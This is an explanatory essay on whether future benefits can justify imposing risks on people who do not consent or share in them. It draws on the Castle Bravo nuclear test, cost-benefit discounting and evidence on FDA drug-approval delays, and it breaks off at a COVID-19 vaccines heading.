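# Can expected future benefits justify putting people at risk now who will not share in them?

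## What is the question, and when does it arise?

Risk imposition is any act or policy that raises someone else's chance of harm. Driving through a town imposes a risk on the people who live there, and so does storing radioactive waste near them. Often the people at risk also benefit from the activity. But some policies endanger people now to benefit others years or decades later. Governments have tested weapons on this reasoning, and some people now defend the rapid development of artificial intelligence in the same way. People disagree about whether a large enough future benefit can make such a policy permissible when those at risk never agreed to it and will not share in the benefit.

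According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), moral philosophers traditionally studied acts whose results are known and left uncertainty to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Decision theorists, however, take values as given. They can multiply the severity of a harm by its probability, but the result is the same whether a person chose the risk or had it forced on them.

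### A weapons test in the Marshall Islands

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which it administered as a United Nations trust territory. The yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Planners had expected 6 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), but the newspaper editor Giff Johnson argues from a memorandum written the week before the test that officials had planned for 12 to 20.

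Radioactive coral dust came down on inhabited atolls. Nobody had warned the islanders or moved them beforehand, as the historian April Brown recounts in the Arms Control Association's *No Promised Land* (2014). Children played in the dust, which looked like snow, and women rubbed it into their hair. The next day American weathermen on Rongerik Atoll were told to stay inside their metal-lined bunkers, and the military evacuated them within hours. The people of Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles from the blast, had no such warning. By the time the military evacuated them on the morning of 3 March, they already had radiation poisoning. Adults there had probably received 60 to 300 rem; a dose of 400 would probably kill half the people exposed to it. In later decades the Marshallese suffered high rates of birth defects, and many Rongelap women needed surgery for thyroid tumours.

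American officials justified the tests more than once by appealing to a wider good. In 1946 a US Navy commodore, Ben Wyatt, asked the 167 people of Bikini to give up their atoll "for the good of mankind". In April 1954, after Bravo, Marshallese representatives petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or, failing that, to see that the United States took every precaution and paid for losses. The State Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, drafted a reply calling the suggestions reasonable and maintaining that the tests served "general peace and security", according to the National Security Archive. Testing continued until 1958, with 67 tests over twelve years by the UN human rights office's count (UN Geneva, 2024).

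Bravo is easy to condemn for reasons that have little to do with the future. The military had moved islanders before earlier tests and could have done so again. Doctors then studied the Rongelap people without asking their consent. Someone who believes that later benefits can justify present dangers can consistently condemn both failures, since neither was needed to get the benefit. But suppose the officials had taken every reasonable precaution, some danger still fell on people who had no say, and the tests did help to keep the peace, as the officials expected. The harder question is whether that benefit would have justified the danger.

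### Who decides, who bears the risk and who gains

A risk-bearer is a person exposed to the added chance of harm. A beneficiary is a person who gains if the risky policy succeeds, whether alive now or not yet born. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, adds a third role, the decision-maker, and notes that the roles are distinct but that one person can hold several at once. A climber alone on a mountain holds all three. On an ordinary road nearly everyone is both a risk-bearer and a beneficiary, because each driver endangers the others and each gets to drive. In the Marshall Islands the roles were almost completely separate. Officials in Washington decided, the islanders bore the risk, and the intended gain was security for the United States and the world at large.

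The word "almost" is needed because "general peace" would benefit the Marshallese too. If the official reply was correct, a fisherman on Rongelap got some of the benefit, as did a farmer in Ohio. A net loser is a risk-bearer whose expected gain from a policy is smaller than their expected loss. The fisherman's share of the benefit was presumably no larger than the farmer's, and his expected loss was vastly larger, so he was a net loser even if the tests achieved what the officials claimed.

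Third-party risk is risk to people who neither chose the activity nor stand to gain from it. Even small activities can create it. When researchers deliberately infect volunteers to study a disease, the infection could spread to people living nearby, a risk that *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* discusses.

The word "risk" causes some confusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five common technical meanings. One is the probability of an unwanted event. Another, now standard in many technical fields, is that probability multiplied by a measure of how bad the event would be, often the number of deaths. It is simplest to use "risk" only for the chance of harm and to call the product "expected deaths" or "expected loss".

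### Agreement and gain

Cases differ mainly in whether the person at risk agreed to the risk and whether they stand to gain from what it is meant to achieve. These two distinctions give four kinds of case.

| | Stands to gain | Does not stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed** | Surgery | Paid dangerous work |
| **Did not agree** | Compulsory vaccination | Fallout from a weapons test |

A surgical patient accepts a small chance of dying during the operation for a larger chance of getting well, and hardly anyone objects. Under compulsory vaccination the law overrides the person's choice, but the vaccine protects the person who receives it as well as others, so someone who complains can at least be told that they benefit too.

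Paid dangerous work is a slightly different case, because workers gain wages even though they may not benefit from what they produce. The US nuclear programme depended on uranium that tens of thousands of workers mined and processed, according to the US Department of Justice's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act*. Miners agreed in advance to bear the risk in return for pay, whereas people living downwind of the tests made no such agreement. The United States now compensates members of both groups under a single law. It pays a one-time sum of $100,000 to people affected by radiation from nuclear tests, and it recently opened the scheme to New Mexico residents who lived downwind and to uranium workers employed after 1971, according to Los Alamos County's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act Information*. Lawmakers evidently thought both groups had a claim, but the miners' claim is harder to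 explain if their agreement settled the matter, unless they did not know what they were agreeing to.

When Wyatt asked the Bikinians to move, with film cameras running, their leader answered that everything was in God's hands. This sounded like a yes, and the Navy began preparing the move. But President Truman had approved the site a month earlier, and the islanders knew nothing about radiation or how long they might be away. Since they could not have refused and did not know what was at stake, it is doubtful that they agreed in any sense that could justify what followed. Consent also comes in degrees. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, contrasts the danger from a liquefied gas plant, which tends to fall on people whether they like it or not, with the danger from a fatty diet, which people choose more freely, though few choose their diet with full information either.

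Whether people stand to benefit from a risk matters even when they cannot consent to it. Binik (2017), in *Does benefit justify research with children?*, observes that a risk to a child is much easier to defend when the treatment may help that child than when only future children would benefit. Cases in the bottom right cell of the table lack both of the usual defences, because the people at risk neither accepted the danger nor stand to gain from it. If anything justifies the risk in these cases, it must be the benefit to others.

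### Ways of not benefiting

People can fail to benefit from a policy for quite different reasons, and the reasons bear on what anyone could do about it.

Some people exposed to the risk will die before the benefit arrives. If a technology will start to save lives in twenty years, this group includes most people who are now eighty, many who are already seriously ill, and everyone the technology itself kills in the meantime. Only a faster benefit, or something given to them now, could make up for the danger.

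Others live long enough to see the benefits arrive but are excluded from them. The new medicine may cost more than they can pay, or the company that makes it may never sell it where they live. Later decisions cause this kind of exclusion, so a government could in principle promise in advance to include everyone who bore the risk. Whether someone who bore the risk should count that promise as a gain depends on how likely the government is to keep it.

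Some people would also refuse the benefit if offered it. They may object to it on religious grounds or prefer the life they have. According to the Arms Control Association, the Atomic Energy Commission reported in June 1954 that the evacuated Rongelap people seemed happy and had better housing on Majuro Atoll than at home. Weeks earlier, the Marshallese petitioners had written that land was the basis of the "very life of the people". An official adding up gains and losses would count the houses as a gain, but it is far from clear that the people living in them would have done so. A calculation that credits people with benefits they do not want will undercount those who lose overall.

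### A case in numbers

An invented case avoids the disputed facts of real ones. A new technology exposes 1,000,000 people now to a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each, or 10 expected deaths. It also has a 50% chance of saving 40 other people in twenty years, or 20 expected lives saved. Nobody has asked the million whether they agree.

Expected benefit is the size of a benefit multiplied by its probability. Here it is 40 × 0.5 = 20 lives. The expected loss is 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10 lives, so the policy's expected net gain is 10 lives.

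The averages leave out how likely each outcome is and who bears the risk. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. Some deaths are therefore almost certain, though no one can say whose, while the benefit has only a 50% chance of occurring. If it does occur, roughly ten people die and 40 live who would otherwise have died. If it doesn't, roughly ten die and no one is saved. Two other policies would also have 10 expected deaths. One carries a 1 in 100,000 chance that the whole million die together, and the other is certain to kill ten people whose names are known beforehand. Many people would judge these three policies very differently.

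Deciding by comparing 20 with 10 also requires aggregation, which means adding up gains and losses across different people. In its simplest form, aggregation ignores the distinctions in the table above. The encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics* explains that, on this view, a large enough advantage to one person can always justify a disadvantage to another, and it makes no moral difference whether I take a risk for my own benefit or expose you to the same risk for my benefit. Someone who accepts simple aggregation may still care about consent, but only because asking people tends to lead to better results.

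A policy can also be judged either ex ante, by each person's prospects beforehand, or ex post, by the harms people end up suffering. Ex ante, each of the million faces a very small risk and has little to complain about, but ex post, about ten people are dead. This difference remains even when the victims stay anonymous. A 1997 assessment by the US National Cancer Institute found that radioactive iodine from bomb tests in Nevada could have caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, the Los Angeles Times (2003) reported. That range is wide, but it is much clearer that there were victims than who they were.

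Even a benefit that is open to everyone can leave some people worse off in prospect. Suppose the million do share in the benefit, and each of them still alive in twenty years would have a 2 in 100,000 chance of being saved by the technology. A healthy young person then comes out ahead, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing their life and nearly twice that chance of having it saved. Anyone with less than an even chance of surviving the twenty years is a net loser, and these are mostly the old and the sick. Counting years of life instead of lives would add some middle-aged people to the losers, since a death now takes away more years than a death in twenty years.

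In the original version, where only other people gain, each of the main theories faces a difficulty. Those who judge by expected benefit can answer that the policy saves ten lives on balance. But they have to explain why it doesn't matter that the people who die are not the people who gain, and whether they would also approve of killing ten people outright to save twenty. They also need to defend the 50% probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes probabilities based on long experience, such as the failure rate of a familiar machine part, from experts' estimates about a new kind of component. A forecast of what a technology will do in twenty years is of the second kind.

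Those who think that rejecting the policy would wrong the 40 must say what complaint these people could have, especially any who are not yet born. Defenders of a right against risk who think a 1 in 100,000 chance of death violates a person's rights must explain why driving through that person's town does not. Those who think such a risk violates no one's rights must explain how a policy that is practically certain to kill several people can wrong none of them.

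Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. They test a principle by looking at each person's objection separately, so they cannot simply compare totals, such as 20 against 10. They first have to settle whether a risk-bearer's objection is to a tiny chance of death (the ex ante reading) or to death itself (the ex post reading). *The Luckless and the Doomed (2018)* places this choice at the center of the contractualist debate about risk. Almost any small risk looks acceptable on the ex ante reading, however many people bear it, while the ex post reading seems to forbid a great many ordinary and useful activities.

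## Why might a large enough future benefit justify the risk?

The simplest defence of the invented policy compares the 20 expected lives saved with the 10 expected deaths. Set out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. A life saved in twenty years counts for as much as a life lost today.
2. A chance of saving lives is worth the number of lives multiplied by the chance.
3. We may add up gains and losses across different people, and the right policy is the one with the best total.
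4. The policy saves 20 expected lives and costs 10, while doing nothing saves and costs none, so the policy is right.

This concludes more than that the policy is permissible. If totals decide, a government that turns the policy down acts wrongly.

People usually defend the first step by pointing out that someone who dies in twenty years loses just as much as someone who dies today. The second step is less obvious, because an even chance of saving 40 people, unlike saving 20 for certain, is a gamble. People usually defend it by considering many decisions together. If a government adopts a hundred policies like this one, and each succeeds or fails independently, about 1,000 people will die and about 2,000 others will be saved. More people would die than be saved only if fewer than about 25 of the policies succeeded, and the chance of that is below one in a million. This argument is much less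 reassuring for a policy that nobody will repeat, or for a hundred policies that all depend on the same forecast.

Most people think that a lifeboat crew who can reach either one swimmer or five should go to the five, which supports the third step. Contractualists resist adding up benefits to different people in this way, but many of them still want to conclude that the crew should go to the five.

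### Putting a price on risk

Governments apply the argument through cost-benefit analysis, which measures both risks and benefits in money. To convert deaths into money, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL), the amount that a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, the VSL is $14.2 million. This is based on what people would pay to avoid a small risk, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for their life. The current American figure for transport policy is also $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

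Each of the million people in the invented case bears this risk, so an analyst would put the expected loss at $142 million and the expected benefit, before any adjustment for time, at $284 million. Economists often estimate a VSL from the extra pay workers get for taking dangerous jobs, and officials then apply it to people who were never asked whether they would accept the risk.

Putting a dollar value on deaths also lets other kinds of benefits outweigh them. If the technology saved no lives but gave consumers $150 million worth of convenience, it would still pass the cost-benefit test.

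The result can also depend on whether we count lives or years of life. Suppose those who die have 40 years left on average and those whom the technology saves have 10. The policy then loses 400 years of life for an expected gain of 200, so it fails when we count years. Economists can price years directly. In new estimates, W. Kip Viscusi values a year of life at $600,000 to $800,000, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Regulators have also disagreed about whether to value some lives more highly than others. In February 2026, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission moved to withdraw guidance that doubled the VSL for children, according to the Federal Register (2026).

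The reasoning behind cost-benefit analysis goes back to a test that the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A policy passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if the winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. The reference entry *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* contrasts this with a Pareto improvement, which leaves some people better off and nobody worse off. Hicks did not recommend that winners always pay, though he wanted reformers to be more explicit about which payments would be appropriate. Kaldor thought whether to pay was a political question on which economists had no special authority. Economists could therefore report that a reform created more wealth than it destroyed without taking a view on who should have it.

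### Does a life saved later count for less?

In their calculations, governments generally reject the first step of the argument. They discount later benefits, multiplying a benefit that arrives in *t* years by 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *r* is the yearly discount rate. In *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis*, Viscusi (2007) calculates that the factor for twenty years at 3% is 0.55. The 20 lives then count as about 11 and the policy passes, but at 4% they count as about 9 and it fails. The break-even rate, which economists call the internal rate of return, is about 3.5%, the rate at which money doubles in twenty years.

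Official discount rates fall on both sides of this line. Under American guidance from 2003, agencies were to report results at both 3% and 7%. The White House budget office replaced that guidance in 2023 with a version that used 2%, then reinstated the old one in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. British officials use 3.5% for most things but 1.5% for effects on health and life, under HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026).

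| Yearly rate | Who uses it | The 20 lives count as | Chance of success needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | No discounting | 20 | 25% |
| 1.5% | UK, for health and life | 14.9 | 34% |
| 2% | US, 2023 version | 13.5 | 37% |
| 3% | US, lower rate | 11.1 | 45% |
| 3.5% | UK, standard rate | 10.05 | 50% |
| 4% | For comparison | 9.1 | 55% |
| 7% | US, higher rate | 5.2 | 97% |

An American agency that followed its instructions would therefore report that the policy both passes and fails. At 3%, the policy fails if the benefit takes more than about 23 years to arrive.

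Viscusi's main argument for discounting is that without it, waiting always looks better than acting. Suppose that $100 million would save 33 lives this year. If a government invests the money at 3% instead, it will have $103 million next year, enough to save 34. The same reasoning applies every year, so the government never saves anyone.

This is a good reason to discount money, but it is less clear that it applies to lives, because lives can't be invested to produce more lives later. In the invented case, the government is choosing between some people's deaths now and other people's deaths later, rather than deciding when to spend a fund. The interest rate seems irrelevant to that choice unless money could save the later people in some other way. If it could, the government should compare the technology with that alternative, which it can do without treating later deaths as less bad.

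Another of Viscusi's objections is harder to answer. Without discounting, a loss of $1 a year that lasts forever adds up to an infinite loss, so no finite benefit could justify causing it. Discounted at 3% a year, the same losses have a present value of about $33. The same reasoning applies to benefits. If a technology would save one extra life every century, forever, without discounting it would justify any finite number of deaths today. Anyone who rejects discounting needs another way to avoid that conclusion, perhaps by allowing for the chance that humanity or the technology will not last.

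Discounting has consequences at least as strange. At a 4% annual rate, preventing one death today counts for more than preventing two in twenty years, even if the two people are already alive and are the first person's children. The economist Frank Ackerman and the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling, whom Viscusi cites, point out that at 5% a billion deaths in 500 years count for less than one death now. Viscusi is not alarmed by such results. He thinks counting future people's interests at the ordinary rate is already quite altruistic, since people today could ignore them altogether.

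It helps to ask what a discount rate is for. HM Treasury builds its 3.5% from three parts:

- 2% because people will probably be richer, so that an extra pound will do them less good
- 1% for the chance of a catastrophe that upsets the whole forecast
- 0.5% for impatience, the plain preference for having good things sooner

The Treasury drops the first part for lives, because an extra year of life is worth no less to a richer person. The second part, the allowance for catastrophe, is reasonable, but it is a claim about probability. An analyst whose 50% chance of success already includes wars and disasters would count them twice by applying it. Only the third part makes a death matter less because of its date, and it is hard to see why the date should matter. Even the Treasury asks officials to test very long projects without this part, citing the Stern Review of climate economics. With the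 catastrophe allowance alone, the 20 lives count as about 16.

The British rules may change. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended a single discount rate of 3% for everything, including health. That alone would give future patients' health less weight, but Freeman and Groom would also let the money value of health rise as incomes grow, by perhaps 2% a year. Together the two changes would make the 20 lives count as about 16.5, slightly more than they do now. They also recommended that officials publish the undiscounted benefits of projects that affect later generations, so that people can discuss fairness separately.

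The policy would not be justified at a discount rate above 3.5%, but the main arguments for a rate that high are about money. Someone who wants to reject the policy will probably need a different reason.

### Deaths from delay and everyday risks

If the government refuses the policy, there is an even chance that 40 people will die in twenty years whom the technology would have saved. Their families will blame an illness or an accident, and will have no reason to connect the death with a decision made two decades earlier. A death that the technology causes may lead to an inquiry and a lawsuit, so officials hear much more about mistaken approvals than mistaken refusals. The same imbalance exists in drug approval, where economists have tried to count the deaths caused by delay. Much of the appeal of the aggregative argument is that it gives such deaths full weight.

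The view also fits how people treat ordinary activities. A new bridge eases traffic for thousands of commuters, and a large enough bridge-building programme will almost certainly kill someone. The law scholar Barbara Fried argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that nearly all useful conduct is like this. A rule against exposing anyone to a risk of serious harm would forbid all action, so any workable rule has to let small benefits to many people justify some risk of grave harm to a few.

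I think this shows that numbers must matter to some extent, though not that we should judge every risk by totals. Fried allows that a mixed theory, which rules out some risks and judges the rest by totals, is plausible. She also observes that people who don't yet know how things will turn out for them would choose roughly the rules with the best total, provided that the chances of gain and loss are spread evenly among them. Roads come closer to meeting that condition than the invented policy does, because most people who live near a new bridge can expect to use it, while the million can expect nothing from the technology.

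### Who makes the estimates

The 50% chance of success is an estimate, and the person who makes it will often want the policy to go ahead. If the true chance is 20%, the policy saves only 8 expected lives and loses 10, but a promoter who puts the chance at 50% will report a net gain of 10, and nobody can check the estimate for twenty years.

This kind of bias can arise even when forecasters are honest. Suppose a hundred teams each make an honest but imprecise forecast about a different technology, and a government approves the ten that look best. Those ten will tend to be ones whose teams guessed too high.

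Viscusi describes how the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds dams, chose its numbers to suit its projects. The Bureau kept building after it had used up most of the good sites. A dam costs a lot up front and pays back slowly, so a low discount rate makes it look more worthwhile. The Bureau favoured rates such as 2.5% and resisted pressure from the budget office to raise them. It also put no money value on flooded scenery or dead fish.

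Recent disputes at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concern both what to count and how to count it. In January 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* (Feldscher, 2026) reported that the agency would stop putting a money value on better health when it sets pollution limits. In February the agency repealed greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and estimated that Americans would save money. Independent modelling in Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* put the cost of the repeal at more than $700 billion over about 25 years. Another analysis, described in Knowledge at Wharton's *The True Cost of Scrapping Vehicle Emissions Standards* (2026), corrected the agency's assumptions and accounting errors and found a net loss of $670 billion. The repeal brings early savings and later harm, the reverse of the invented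 policy, but in both cases the people who favour the decision also estimate its effects.

A defender of the aggregative argument can reply that this is a complaint about bad estimates, and that opponents of a technology have their own reasons to exaggerate its dangers. Both points are fair, but anyone who wants the best total should also want a decision rule that works with the forecasts governments actually get. Such a rule might require outsiders to make the estimates, or require the expected benefits to exceed the expected harms by a wide margin when the technology's promoters make them.

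### Who pays

The other weakness is that a total leaves out who gains and who loses, and better forecasts would not fix that. The policy has the same net gain of ten lives whether the million are a random sample of the country or the poorest people in it, and whether or not they share in the benefit.

The Kaldor-Hicks test was meant to deal with this by separating the size of the gain from its distribution. But here the winners could not compensate all the losers, because about ten of the losers will be dead. In principle, the winners could pay each of the million people $142 beforehand for the risk. But the winners are people twenty years from now, some perhaps not yet born, and Viscusi notes that future generations cannot transfer resources to the present. Today's taxpayers could pay instead, but that would make them losers too.

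Some economists reply that losses even out: a person who loses from one policy will gain from another, so nearly everyone does better in the long run if governments always choose the policy with the largest total benefit. This is plausible for bridges and bus routes, but it fails for anyone whom an early policy kills and for groups who lose repeatedly. *Harming Irreparably* makes this kind of complaint about the economists who used the Kaldor-Hicks test to defend financial liberalisation. It argues that they knew liberalisation would hurt many people, and that the harm often fell on the most vulnerable.

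Cost-benefit analysts can give extra weight to gains and losses among the poor, and British officials do. These weights depend on income, not on whether the person who bears a risk also shares in the benefit. The analyst must also decide whose gains and losses to include. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026) defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom. A government that applied such a definition to a weapons test on a foreign atoll would leave the islanders out of the total.

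## How many lives has slow drug approval cost?

People have tried to count the deaths caused by approving drugs too slowly and too quickly. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. Patients who would have benefited go without the drug during the review, but if the review ends too soon, patients may take something that injures them or does nothing for them. The delay that regulation adds before a useful drug reaches patients is called drug lag. The death counts are evidence of how much harm waiting can do, but they are much less relevant to whether a government may endanger one group for the sake of another, because people who take a new medicine usually hope to benefit from it themselves.

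A regulator can err by approving a bad drug or by holding back a good one. The second error attracts much less notice because its victims die of a disease they already had. *Deadly Overcaution*, an essay from about 1990 by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns against regulation, repeats a complaint from Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the FDA. Schmidt said he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. AIDS was an exception because its patients were organised and knew which drugs were awaiting approval. In October 1988 they demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency then made experimental drugs somewhat easier to get.

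### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

Thalidomide, a sedative, went on sale in Germany in 1957 and later in more than 40 countries. It caused severely deformed limbs and other defects in about 10,000 babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the application while she looked into reports of nerve damage. News of the birth defects broke in 1961, before she decided, and the drug never went on general sale there. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimates that this avoided 10,000 to 19,000 American casualties.

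But Kelsey was worried about a different side effect. The Cato Institute (2024) corrects the common story that the FDA had already rejected thalidomide, and argues that it might well have approved the drug in the end. Gieringer notes that 13 out of 22 later animal experiments failed to show the defects. Waiting helped Americans mainly because patients elsewhere were taking the drug, which revealed the danger.

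Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Under a 1938 law, companies had to show that a drug was safe, and they could then sell it unless the FDA objected. The amendments also required companies to prove that a drug worked, and barred sales until the FDA approved it. Critics often point out that thalidomide's problem was safety, which the 1938 law already covered.

Average review times rose from seven months in 1962 to thirty in 1967, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute. The pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna compared the United States with Britain and found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable new drugs. Drugs that reached both countries arrived in the United States six months earlier on average between 1962 and 1965, but in Britain 15 months earlier between 1966 and 1971. Wardell (1979) reported in *Rx* that the United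 States was the 51st country to approve the tuberculosis drug rifampin and the 106th to approve the antibacterial co-trimoxazole.

These comparisons show a lag in approval, but a late approval does not always lead to deaths. Some of the late drugs had close substitutes, and others treated conditions that are not fatal.

### The drugs that never arrived

The economist Sam Peltzman published the first influential estimate of the harm done by the law in 1973. He projected how many new drugs companies would have introduced if earlier trends had continued, and compared this with the number they did introduce. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), Peltzman concluded that the law had cut the number of drugs with a new active molecule from 41 a year to 16.

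Congress had wanted some fall in the number of new drugs, since the law was meant to keep out those that didn't work. Peltzman therefore checked whether the drugs introduced after the law were any better. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective had a slightly larger share of sales than before, and new drugs as a group kept their sales no better than earlier ones had. He concluded that the law did consumers as much harm as a 5 to 10% tax on their medicines.

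Peltzman's estimate is in dollars and includes no total of lives lost. He judged a drug's value by what people spent on it, and Gieringer objects that worthless patent medicines have often sold very well. A more serious objection is that the law may not have caused the whole fall in new drugs. The number of new drugs began to fall some months before the law took effect, and it fell abroad too. Companies may also have become more careful on their own after thalidomide.

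American drug introductions fell by 54% relative to British ones, whereas a worldwide shortage of ideas would have affected both countries. The comparison doesn't rule out greater caution among American companies, but a later study that used only data from the 1970s, long after the scandal, also found that regulation had cut introductions by 60%.

### Practolol and other beta blockers

Wardell estimated that practolol would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. Practolol was an early beta blocker, a type of drug that reduces the strain on the heart. British doctors had prescribed it, but Americans could not get it.

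Practolol is an awkward example because it also injured people. British regulators had received 2,185 reports of suspected reactions by November 1978, according to a minister's answer in Hansard (1978), the record of Parliament. About 1,130 mentioned eye damage, 309 deafness and 197 sclerosing peritonitis, a thickening of the abdominal lining that can block the bowel. The first 1,620 or so reports included 25 deaths, according to an answer from that January, also in Hansard (1978). The minister cautioned both times that the drug might not have caused every case, but doctors tend to report only some of the reactions they see.

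Even if the true number of deaths was many times higher, it would be far below 10,000 a year. In a trial of 3,038 patients recovering from heart attacks, fewer died among those who took practolol, although the researchers stopped the trial early because of the reactions. The injuries therefore don't show that Wardell was wrong to think the drug would save more lives than it took.

Wardell relied heavily on hindsight when he called practolol's toxicity small and controllable. By 1979 doctors knew what to look for, but according to Gieringer, it had taken 250,000 patient-years of British use to find out. If Americans had started taking practolol when the British did, they would have suffered the same injuries, and some of the injured would have been patients whose lives were not in danger.

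The FDA was also probably not to blame in this case, since no company ever applied to sell practolol in the United States. Another beta blocker, propranolol, had been on the American market since 1968. Doctors could legally have given it to heart attack patients, though few were willing to prescribe a drug for a use the FDA had not approved.

Timolol, a later beta blocker, gives a better estimate. A trial published in 1981 showed that it prevented deaths from second heart attacks, and the FDA approved it for that use seven months later. By the agency's figures, the drug could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so Gieringer estimates that 4,000 to 5,800 people died because of the seven-month delay. Even this estimate assumes that every suitable patient would have started treatment at once. He also gives a figure of 45,000 to 70,000 deaths by counting from 1974, when the first evidence about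 beta blockers and second heart attacks appeared. That figure would be right only if doctors would have treated everyone based on early findings. Adding it to Wardell's 10,000 a year would double-count deaths, because practolol and timolol would mostly have saved the same people.

### A decade of delays

To estimate the deaths caused by delay across all drugs, Gieringer looked at eleven causes of death that medicines had helped to reduce. He asked medical experts how much of the fall in death rates between 1950 and 1977 was due to new drugs, and estimated that the drugs prevented 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people by the end of the period. In a population of about 200 million, that is 100,000 to 204,000 lives saved a year.

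If a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year arrives a year late, 1,000 people die who would have been saved. Delaying all the drugs by a year would therefore have caused a total of 100,000 to 204,000 deaths over 27 years, or about 37,000 to 76,000 per decade. Gieringer adjusted for approval times of 8 to 19 months, left out tuberculosis at the low end, and estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths per decade.

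He weighed this against the disasters that the FDA had prevented. He compared the United States with countries that had looser rules and credited the agency with avoiding about 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case. Most of these would have been disabling injuries.

About three-quarters of the lives Gieringer counts as lost to delay come from drugs for high blood pressure and the strokes it causes. He concedes that doctors made little use of these drugs for more than a decade after the first ones appeared, until public campaigns encouraged treatment. Earlier approval would have saved fewer people if the drugs had then gone unused. He also acknowledges that most of the drugs behind his figures reached the market before 1962, when delays were short, so in effect he multiplied their benefits by the delays of a different period. And he counted all of the review time as delay,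 though even an efficient agency needs some time to read an application.

Other omissions understate the harm of slow approval. Gieringer left out people whom earlier approval would have spared a crippling stroke, and drugs that companies gave up on because approval was too expensive.

His result also depends on counting lives instead of years of life. Strokes mostly kill older people, while thalidomide harmed babies. If each person who dies from delay loses ten years of life and each drug casualty loses fifty, counting a disabling injury as a death, his low estimate comes to 210,000 years lost through delay and 250,000 saved by caution. On his high estimate, delay still loses more years than caution saves, 1.2 million against 500,000, even with the worst-case number of casualties.

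### What happened when reviews got faster

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to deadlines for its reviews. The average approval time fell from 24.2 months in 1991 to 14.2 in 2002. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts*, attribute about two-thirds of the fall to the new system.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated the benefits and harms of faster drug review. Using drug sales, they calculated that earlier access was worth $14 billion to $31 billion to consumers and companies, which they converted into 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. An earlier version put the low end at 180,000. They estimated a loss of at most about 56,000 years of life from drugs that companies had withdrawn for safety reasons, assuming that faster review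 was to blame for every withdrawal and that the drugs had helped nobody.

The gain looks at least two and a half times as large as the loss, but the two figures measure different things. The 140,000 extra years of life were estimated rather than observed, in effect by counting every $100,000 of economic gain as one year. Between a third and a half of that economic gain was extra profit for drug companies. Viscusi's recent value for a year of life is $600,000 to $800,000. At that value, even after allowing for inflation, the same gain would convert to far fewer years and would no longer clearly exceed the upper limit on the loss. That limit also leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market.

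In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that the FDA approved many drugs in the last two months before a deadline. Companies were more likely to withdraw these drugs than others for safety reasons, and these drugs were also more likely to end up with severe warnings. FDA officials disputed the data, but Carpenter's group found the same pattern after making corrections. Hurried reviewers may have missed problems, but difficult applications may also take longer to review and so pile up at the deadline.

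In *The Risk We Bear*, the economist Mary Olson (2008) found that drugs reviewed faster had more reports of serious adverse reactions. The FDA tends to speed up reviews of drugs for very sick people, who have more medical crises whatever they take. A study like this must therefore adjust for differences between patients, and it may not do so fully.

In *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval Has Also Seen Increased Black-Box Warnings and Market Withdrawals*, Frank and colleagues (2014) compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. Within sixteen years of approval, about 27% of the later drugs had received the FDA's most serious warning or been withdrawn, compared with 21% of the earlier ones. Better monitoring may explain some of the increase.

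*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2017) followed 222 drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 and found new safety problems with about a third of them. These problems were more common among drugs approved close to a deadline, but less common among drugs reviewed in under 200 days. Quick approval seems to add little danger when the case is easy, but may add a good deal when reviewers must finish a hard case by a fixed date.

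### COVID-19 vaccines

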